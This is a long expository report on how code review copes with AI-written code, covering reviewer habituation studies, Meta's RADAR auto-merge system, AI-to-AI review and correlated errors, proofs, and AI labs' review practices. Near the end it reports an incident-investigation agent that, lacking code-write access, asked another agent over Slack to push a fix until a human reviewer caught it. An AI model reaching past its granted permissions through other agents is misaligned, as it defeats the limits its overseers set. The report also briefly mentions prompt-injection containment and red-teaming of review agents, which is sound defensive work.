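Coverage can improve while people read each change less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in AIDev by following 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

The researchers also sorted each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Between the first group and the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

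These reviewers may have become careless through habit, but the agents may also have improved and given them less to criticise. Yu and colleagues favour habit because experience with agents predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and the size of agents' pull requests hardly changed. Approval of people's pull requests fell in the same repositories, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the researchers did not measure code quality directly, and all the agents were updated during the study. A better test would be to add known faults to some pull requests and count how many the reviewers find in their first month and in their sixth.

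The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. As the queue example shows, a modest rise in load could cause this if reviewers were already busy. The extra load could also lead them to comment less, whether or not they trusted the agents more.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half from early 2024, when the researchers could not detect any AI-written pull requests. By the end of the study, they could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, and they treat that figure as a minimum.

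Comments per line are a rough measure of reviewers' attention. If an agent uses 400 lines where a person would have used 200, the rate halves even if the reviewer makes the same five comments. The human review rate for pull requests from people who operate fleets of agents fell below 30% across all the repositories, but only to about 40% in a fixed group of active ones. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from new repositories where human review is less common.

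Some evidence also suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were being careful, or that the agents kept failing to do what reviewers asked.

The public data is stronger evidence of a decline in visible comments than of a decline in coverage. It should not be combined directly with company figures, because a firm can require an approval and pay someone to give it, and its reviewers can question the author in person. Many public repositories have only one active developer, who may have nobody to ask. Firms also have reasons to accept less human review, as the company with the output target did, so paying reviewers does not guarantee closer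 attention.

### Maintainers who cannot add reviewers

The firms in Chen and Stratton's study could move engineers from coding to review, but a volunteer project usually has only a few people who know the code well, and nobody can assign them more hours. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are receiving more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time. Earlier research cited by He et al. found that extra AI-assisted output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

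A project can fall behind on reviews even if it rejects every bad change quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for reviews and a proper review takes 30 minutes, so she can review 10 changes. Eight good changes arrive each week, and she keeps up. Agents then send another 24 a week, of which two are good. If she needs five minutes to reject each of the 22 bad ones, she spends 110 minutes on them and has time to review only six of the ten good changes.

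The person who sends a bad change bears almost none of this burden. The same imbalance affected curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its bug bounty paid outsiders for reporting real security flaws, but the project closed it in early 2026 because worthless reports, many written with AI, were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. Someone with an AI tool could produce a convincing report in minutes and lose nothing if it was wrong, while a maintainer had to investigate whether the flaw existed. The same few maintainers have to read both bug reports and pull requests.

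Ending the payments removed the reward for both guessing and finding real flaws, so the maintainers might receive fewer valid reports. That may be a reasonable trade if they were too busy with false reports to deal with the valid ones promptly.

Recruiting another maintainer takes time and trust. In the xz Utils attack, people complaining about slow progress pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control with the attacker. Maintainers of overloaded projects face the same kind of pressure, even when every complaint is sincere.

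Some projects instead close pull requests unread, as the maintainers of Transformers may do when a newcomer's pull request looks agent-written. This saves the maintainers time, but they will sometimes mistake a newcomer's own work for an agent's. That newcomer may not submit another change, and volunteer projects find most of their future reviewers among people who contribute repeatedly.

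## Automated review, tests and proofs as substitutes for reading, 2025–2026

Closing pull requests unread saves volunteers time, but companies usually want to merge the work their agents produce. Meta therefore built a system that selects which changes can be merged without a human reading them.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the growth in code that prompted the automation. Over one year, significant lines of code per change merged by people rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, the average developer was producing about three times as many lines a month. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of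 changes waiting.

### How RADAR decides what to merge

If an AI agent at Meta deletes a function that no other code uses, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) first sorts the change by its author and source, which determine the checks that follow.

| Source of the change | Main requirements for skipping human review before merging |
|---|---|
| Program that makes one fixed, fully specified kind of edit | People have approved the program itself |
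| AI tool that rewrites code in bulk | Risk score and AI review of each change |
| AI agent following a saved prompt, called a runbook | Runbook's safety record, daily limit, risk score and AI review |
| Person | Eligible author and files, very low risk score and AI review |

The agent in this example is following a runbook for removing unused code, so RADAR next checks whether that runbook is eligible. In the past 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (faults affecting Meta's live services). People must also have undone or rejected few of its changes, and it must have produced enough merged changes to judge its record by. Each runbook has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 changes for one with a good record. RADAR also excludes some code altogether, including open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law.

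A machine-learning model then scores the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Changes from runbooks on an approved list must be among the safest 50%, and those from other runbooks among the safest 20%. Changes that people write must, by default, be among the safest 5%. Each organisation within Meta can adjust these limits, and one has set its own so loosely that agents' changes effectively skip this step.

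Next, a language model reads the code. It looks for signs of safety, such as removed unused code or an added log message, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security flaws or large structural changes. The model can accept the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.

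RADAR also relies on automated tests and other rule-based checks. The agent builds and tests its change before submitting it, and tries again if something fails. For human-written changes, RADAR checks the build and test results before running the AI review.

If the agent's change passes everything, RADAR merges it after a set period unless a person rejects it first. A person whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that later review.

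### Low incident rates among selected changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

RADAR receives changes that Meta has selected as low-risk, so these low rates do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Deleting an unused function, for example, would rarely cause an incident no matter who reviewed it.

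The risk score alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident.

| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Share that would cause an incident | 1.2% | 0.09% | 0.2% |

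The unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate before any review. RADAR also applies other rules, which probably widen the gap.

The score is still useful because someone who reads only the flagged changes will read about 83 for each bad one, compared with 500 if she picks changes at random. But eight bad changes pass among the other 9,000, and another check has to catch them. The reading also grows with the number of changes. If that number doubles and the proportions stay the same, reviewers will have 2,000 flagged changes to read, and 16 bad changes will pass.

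Adams and colleagues calculated the rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge itself. Some of those may never have been merged, and so could not have caused an incident. Including them could lower the rate by a factor of 1.6 at most, so it matters much less than the selection.

According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their review did not cover problems that never become incidents, such as a new dependency that makes a module harder to change. Meta could learn more by sending a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers before merging them, then comparing the two halves.

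Meta has since relaxed one of the risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety. They do not report the earlier approval rate, and they acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", compared with changes that people reviewed. This cannot be right as written, because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They do not give the underlying times. Brian Houck of DX, writing in the company's newsletter, Engineering Enablement, takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, or a reduction of about 70%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Selection affects these comparisons too, since simple changes are usually quicker to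 review.

### Faster reviews but no easier workload

AI can also help people review code without making the decision for them. To examine whether this eases the workload, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They do not name the developers' company, but three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft.

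Newman and colleagues asked whether people had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI-written comments on the pull requests they reviewed, and how often each happened. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The researchers suspect that a heavy workload leads people to use AI, rather than that AI makes the workload worse.

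Yet 78% of respondents to the relevant questions thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Faster reviews can still take more time in total if there are more of them. Suppose a developer used to review 16 pull requests a week at 30 minutes each, which took eight hours. AI cuts the time to 20 minutes each, but her colleagues now use coding agents and send her 30 pull requests a week, so she spends ten hours on review.

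AI review also creates some work, because reviewers have to check each comment and still look for what the AI missed. About 54% of respondents said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex at least that often. Respondents most commonly used AI to understand a pull request or guide their own review (79%), while 23% let it post comments automatically without editing them.

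The survey cannot show what would have happened without AI review, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of it and people could choose how much to use it. The result is good evidence that AI review had not solved the problem of volume at this company, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume at Salesforce, a business software company, rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest pull requests stopped rising and sometimes fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers were no longer reading them properly. They thought AI review alone would not be enough. Their tool groups related edits from different files, so that a reviewer can see, for example, a change to the login rules beside the matching change to the login page. It also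 flags and explains likely faults, but people still approve the code. This account comes from the tool's developers, who do not report whether reviewers using it catch more faults.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 public projects and found that reviews involving AI agents were often faster than reviews by people alone, but no better. The study judged quality by warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, which do not show how many defects the reviewers missed. It also found that teams tended to use agents on larger changes.

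Developers in the Microsoft survey found it particularly helpful when authors checked their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before asking for a review. This moves work from the reviewer to the author and gives the author a reason to read the code, which matters when an agent wrote it. But an author who only tells the same agent to check its work may learn very little about the code.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

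In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, about 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and could benefit if companies decided they needed a separate reviewer.

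The agents had not replaced human reviewers in most of these organisations. According to 82% of respondents, developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But those reviews were often incomplete. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

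AI products also review AI-written code on GitHub. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same AI product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different one. Together, these were only about 9% of the agent-written pull requests they found. They could identify the product but not always the model behind it, and people may have reviewed some of the same changes.

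A second reviewer is most useful if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each reviewer misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first leaves 20 faults and the second leaves 4 of those. If both miss the same faults, all 20 remain after two approvals.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which language models updated programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judged whether their own versions still behaved the same way. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3, so identical code can produce a different answer. Overall, the models caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour they had introduced. The model that made the most mistakes caught all of them, while another approved all of its own. Sometimes a model correctly explained the difference between Python versions and still concluded that the program's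 behaviour had not changed. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a review reached the right conclusion.

Having a different model review the code does not always help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each program, without being able to run it, and either kept or rewrote it.

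| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. But GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse because it broke 13 that had been correct. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. Running tests after the review would probably have prevented some of these errors, and a reviewer that only wrote comments could not have broken anything directly.

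Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining models. A smaller model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song also had to exclude one set of results because its origin was uncertain, so the experiment gives only modest support for using two models.

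The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from an experiment on writing code, not reviewing it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They kept 48 programs that had passed the same 200 tests and ran them all on a million new inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

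The same model wrote some of the 48 programs in different programming languages, which would make shared mistakes more likely. But programs from different agent systems also failed together, as did programs that human programmers wrote for the same task in a 1986 experiment. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. A human or model reviewer who reads the same unclear instructions may well misunderstand them in the same way.

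Combining the programs still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 131. If the failures had been unrelated, the groups would have averaged less than one. Similarly, adding reviewers who miss some of the same mistakes can reduce errors, but by much less than you would expect from multiplying their individual error rates.

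### The dispute over what review is for

These experiments count mistakes, but programmers disagree about whether finding mistakes is the main purpose of review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) takes the most radical position, arguing that agents can now find defects, enforce coding standards and explain changes at a lower cost than people. Under its proposal, people would approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable. The paper argues that requiring people to review everything else creates a queue and gives false reassurance, because a tired reviewer will approve plausible code whose tests pass.

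The second half of that argument is stronger than the first. Reviewers often approve code they don't fully understand, as many respondents to the LeadDev survey admitted. But Monperrus relies partly on agents' high scores on coding benchmarks, and METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed one of those benchmarks. Monperrus also accepts that a model reviewing its own code may miss the faults it introduced, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

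Houck thinks the main benefit of code review is that it helps a team understand its software. He notes that only a small share of the review comments Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft were about defects. During a review, a junior engineer can see what an experienced colleague questions and why, and each person learns something about what the others are building. If a machine approves the change, the code may be just as good, but the team misses what it would have learned from reviewing it.

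Houck's strongest argument is that the loss builds up gradually. A team might sensibly decide that one change is safe enough to skip reviewing, then decide the same about the next thousand. Each decision saves time, and the incident rate may stay low. Months later, the team has to fix an outage or redesign a module, and nobody remembers why the code was written that way. Recovering those reasons then takes far more work than a conversation would have taken at the time. A system like RADAR could be entirely successful by its own measures and still cause this problem.

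Houck thinks AI should do routine checks and identify risky changes so that people can spend their time on the changes where discussion is most useful, rather than reading everything. He regards RADAR as a careful attempt to do this, and points out that its developers also recognise the risk to shared knowledge.

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, agrees that teams need this knowledge but thinks a pull request is a poor way to spread it. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she asks why a team should wait until the code is finished to discuss whether it is the right code.

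Laycock writes, "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs." She would have the team compare designs at a whiteboard before anyone writes code or instructs an agent. Junior engineers would learn by pairing with a colleague to work through problems. Automated checks would enforce the agreed module boundaries on every change. People would review finished code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change affects security, could disrupt many other parts of the system, or makes the team uneasy.

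Her best argument is that reading diffs was never a reliable way to learn how a system works. A reviewer can approve 60 small dependencies without noticing that they have joined two modules. Discussing the intended boundary and then checking it automatically would protect it better, and would take no longer when agents write ten times as much code.

The Microsoft survey partly supports each of them. Among respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 62% said reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and only 19% disagreed. This suggests review is already losing some of the value that Houck wants to protect. But more people agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs less before submitting code, so teams were not generally replacing review with the earlier conversations that Laycock recommends. One interviewee called code review "my main mechanism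 for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to let an agent do it.

Laycock's approach seems better for a team whose members can plan and work together. It is much harder to apply in an open-source project, where a stranger may submit a finished change. The approach also depends on the agent following the agreed design, which a person or a tool still has to check. Neither Houck nor Laycock measured how well teams understand their code under the two approaches. A company could ask engineers to explain a sample of modules, then compare the explanations from teams that review most changes with those from teams that design together and review only exceptions.

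### What tests and proofs can replace

Whichever approach a team takes, it can read less code by checking more of the code's behaviour automatically. A test is enough when someone knows the right answer for a particular input and cares only about that answer. Tests suit the fast multiplication routine described earlier, because a computer can compare thousands of its answers with those of the slow version.

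But tests cover only the inputs that someone chooses. A program with the average failure rate in the interceptor experiment has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests, so all 48 passing is weak evidence about rare cases.

An agent that misunderstands a request can write the wrong code and then write a test that expects the wrong answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models concentrated on the mistakes those models tend to make and neglected the more varied mistakes of people. That might be less of a problem for AI-written code, but it suggests that a large number of generated tests can cover a narrow range of faults. The paper argues that changes should therefore be checked against a specification, a statement of what the program must do, and not by another model's opinion. It acknowledges that none of the studies it cites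 directly measured how often an AI author and an AI reviewer make the same mistakes.

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, provided the specification is precise enough. Someone writes the specification in mathematical form, then a person or an agent writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, such as Lean, tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. The checker also does not have a language model's blind spots, because it does not judge whether an argument looks plausible.

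The document loader in the training program provides a simple example. It writes lists of token numbers to disk and later reads them back. Its specification might be

read(write(*t*)) = *t*

for every list *t* of numbers from 0 to 99,999. A test would try some lists, but a proof would cover all of them.

Suppose the loader still stores each token in 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values, and discards any higher bits. Token 70,000 would then come back as 70,000 − 65,536 = 4,464. The specification is false for this program, so the agent cannot prove it. A test might miss the fault if its sample documents contained only common tokens with low numbers.

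The agent could respond by storing the tokens in a larger format. If it instead changed the specification to cover only numbers from 0 to 65,535, the proof would succeed and the checker would correctly accept it, but the loader would still damage any document containing token 70,000. A reviewer could catch this by reading one line of the specification, if she knew the vocabulary size.

A specification can also be wrong from the start. The engineer who wrote the word filter might have specified that it must keep a document if and only if it has at least 50 words separated by spaces. Her program meets that specification and still removes long Chinese articles. Her colleague would still have to ask how words are counted, but about the specification instead of the code.

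| Question about a change | Can tests answer it? | Can a machine-checked proof answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code give the right answer for these 200 inputs? | Yes | Yes, if the specification covers them |
| Does it give the right answer for every input? | Only if the tests can try them all | Yes, if the specification defines the right answer |
| Is it fast enough? | Yes, for the cases measured | Only if the specification limits the running time |
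| Does the specification describe what users need? | No | No |
| Does the code belong in this module? | Only if someone has written the rule as a check | Only if someone has written the rule as a specification |
| Does anyone on the team understand why it works this way? | No | No |

Proofs save the most reading when the specification is much shorter than the code and changes less often. Agents could then rewrite the loader every week, and the rest of the team could safely ignore the details as long as other modules relied only on properties in the specification. Parnas recommended this kind of encapsulation, and proofs add a machine check that each new version meets the specification.

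Proofs are much less useful when people cannot say precisely what they want, as with the model that scores training documents for quality. A proof could show that the surrounding program drops every document scoring below 0.3, but not that 0.3 is a sensible threshold or that the score measures quality.

A team that lets agents merge any code with a valid proof should therefore protect the specification more carefully than the code. It could store specifications in separate files and require a named owner to approve every edit to them. The owner would need to know what the users want, but would have far fewer lines to read than a code reviewer would.

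## What AI labs report about reviewing their own code, 2025–2026

AI models now write much of the code that labs use to train, test and monitor models, and that code has to pass review like any other software. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* is one of the most detailed accounts of how a lab handles this.

### Eight times as many lines

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into production. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

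Anthropic reports in an essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay, it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The eightfold figure can't be exact for both baselines, because output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a baseline of 2021 to 2024 and puts output at 2.5 times that level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. Most of the increase therefore came within about six months.

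Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa attributes this mainly to two things: agents may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may ask them for things that were never worth writing by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. The central estimate was 1.83 times as many, though Kwa calls it sketchy.

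Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If agents need 1.83 lines where she needed one, those 800 lines are equivalent to about 437 of hers. If a quarter of that work is worth a tenth as much as her old code, she produces the equivalent of about 340 lines a day, or 3.4 times as much as before.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding has an output of

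output = √(code × other work)

where both quantities start at 1. If code rises to 8 and other work stays the same, output rises to 2.8. If useful code rises only to 3.4, output rises to 1.8. Kwa's own central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5, but other people at METR disagree with it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much, which the company itself thinks is too high.

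Lines of code are still a fairly good measure of how much there is to read, even though these discounts make them a poor measure of output. A reviewer has to read all 800 lines, however little they contribute. At 200 lines an hour, that takes four hours, compared with half an hour for 100 lines. If Anthropic's engineers each merged 800 lines a day and read each other's code at that pace, they would spend half of every working day reviewing.

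Anthropic reports that human review has become "a new bottleneck", and warns that it could limit AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company cites Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to finish a change, the whole process can't become more than five times as fast, even if writing the code takes no time.

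### What staff think of the code

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they used to. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Both figures depend on another Claude model's judgement of which sessions succeeded.

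The only evidence on whether people can build on the code is opinion. Anthropic reports that its staff do not fully agree, but that many believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now. A highlighted summary in the same essay leaves out "many believe" and presents this as fact. Staff have also had only a few months to work with the newest code. In the controlled tests of agent-written code, some problems appeared only when an agent later tried to change the code.

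One employee described good days, when everything is automated, and bad days, when "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A single remark can't show how common this loss of comprehension is, but success rates and counts of merged lines would not detect it.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel. The agents check their findings to remove false alarms, rank the rest by severity, and post a summary and comments on specific lines. Large or complex changes get more agents and a closer reading. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the system to customers, the average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

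In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from checking its users' identities. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have noticed the problem on their own. The agents also report faults in code near the change. While reviewing a change for TrueNAS, an outside storage software project, they found an existing bug that was silently erasing stored encryption keys.

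| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before the system | 16% |
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, with the system | 54% |
| Pull requests over 1,000 lines in which the agents found something | 84% |
| Pull requests under 50 lines in which the agents found something | 31% |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

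The rise from 16% to 54% means that far more changes now receive comments, but it does not show that people read the changes more carefully, because the figures include the agents' own comments. The last figure suggests that false alarms are uncommon, although a busy engineer might ignore a mistaken comment without marking it as wrong. It also leaves out bugs that the agents did not mention.

### The test on past incidents

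Anthropic tried to measure missed bugs by running the automated reviewer on old code changes. It found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users.

All these bugs had escaped the checks Anthropic used at the time, so the result is good evidence that the automated reviewer can catch bugs that an existing process misses, even one run by skilled engineers. The reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of these bugs.

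The test cannot show whether the automated reviewer is better than a person, because it used only bugs that people had already missed. Suppose human reviewers stopped 900 serious bugs over several years and missed 90, which caused incidents, and the automated reviewer catches 30 of those 90. If it would also have caught all 900 of the others, it could replace the human reviewers. If it would have caught only 600 of them, replacing people would let through 360 serious bugs instead of 90.

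Anthropic also does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised on the old changes. A correct warning is less useful if an engineer has to find it among fifty mistaken ones. Anthropic's review agents can also look up past incidents, and Anthropic does not say whether it kept them from seeing records of the incidents in the test. If they had access to those records, the result would be too favourable.

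The test covers only faults that disrupted one product, so it provides no evidence about training code or about changes that work but make a module harder to maintain.

### Which changes a person still has to approve

When Anthropic introduced its code reviewer to customers, output per engineer had roughly tripled in a year, and the company wrote that approving a change was "still a human call". Its practice had changed by the time output had risen eightfold. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that some entire codebases have strict human approval processes.

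An automated system can approve the remaining changes. It logs the reasons for each approval, and people later examine a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Meta also lets machines approve some low-risk changes, but it has published how many it merged that way. Clinton gives no such number, so outsiders can't tell whether people at Anthropic still approve most changes or only a few.

At Anthropic, security checks begin before anyone opens a pull request. Claude reads a project's design and looks for likely weaknesses, and a team may approve its own project if Claude rates the risk low enough. Coding agents are given written guidelines on avoiding known kinds of mistakes, which Anthropic updates when an agent discovers a new kind. The agents work on remote machines that can contact only an approved list of internet addresses, which limits the damage if an agent follows malicious instructions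 in a document and tries to send data elsewhere.

After an agent or engineer opens a pull request, several review agents each look for a narrow kind of problem, and conventional scanning software also checks the code. Tests check rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data." New review agents start in a trial mode where a person must approve their comments, and staff try to slip malicious changes past these agents.

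Clinton writes that separate review agents do not share biases and blind spots. That claim is probably too strong if the agents use the same underlying model. Giving each agent its own task and context should make their mistakes differ more, but in the missile-interceptor experiment described earlier, even programs from different agent systems failed on some of the same inputs.

Human approval did stop one problem at Anthropic. The company had an agent that investigated incidents and could read production logs, write documents and post messages, but could not change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on Slack, one that could write code, and asked it to push a fix. A person caught the request at a review stage, and Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for the other agents it can reach. Reading the code for the fix might not have revealed the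 problem, because the code could have been correct.

### Google's figures

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and AI was not significantly accelerating the process from end to end. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

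Google's 88% and Anthropic's 80% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Anthropic counts lines by who wrote them, while Google counts changes in which a person played some part. If an engineer asks an agent for a new function, corrects its first attempt and merges the second, Anthropic would count every line as Claude's, and Google would count the change as one that a person steered.

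Steering a change is also different from reviewing it. An engineer can give an agent detailed instructions and merge the result without reading it, or carefully review a change that the agent began and finished alone. The remaining 12% may therefore have had thorough human review or none.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The interview makes Google's earlier finding, from October, of no significant acceleration sound less settled. Both statements can still be true, because such help could be important without speeding up the whole process much.

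### An OpenAI product with no hand-written code

In a February 2026 post on what it calls harness engineering, OpenAI described a software product for which its Codex agents wrote all the code, tests and documentation. In five months, a team that began with three engineers and grew to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached roughly a million lines. People could review the pull requests but did not have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing.

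That is about as much code as the Transformers library contains, and far too much for such a small team to read closely in five months. The team instead relied on strict structural rules. It divided each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top. Code in one layer may use only the layers below it, and services that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface.

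Automated checks reject any change that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix it. Dependencies run in only one direction, so the layers cannot form a loop like the one that a single line created in the earlier six-module example. OpenAI's check would always block such a line, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

Despite the rules about layers, the code deteriorated in other ways because Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they could not keep up. They then wrote down their main principles, such as using shared tools instead of writing new copies, and had agents regularly search for code that broke them. These agents open small clean-up pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

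OpenAI's clean-up resembles the regular rewriting that Cunningham's team did by hand, and it gives agents time to refactor, which the SlopCodeBench experiment did not. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a similar codebase that lacked the clean-up, so its benefit is hard to judge. The company also acknowledges that it does not know how coherent the design of such a system will remain over several years. The product was a test version for internal users and a few outsiders, and a mistake in it would probably matter less than one in the code that trains a model.

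### Faults that passed Anthropic's checks

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem after users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. It traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. A routine change to how the company spread work among its servers then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

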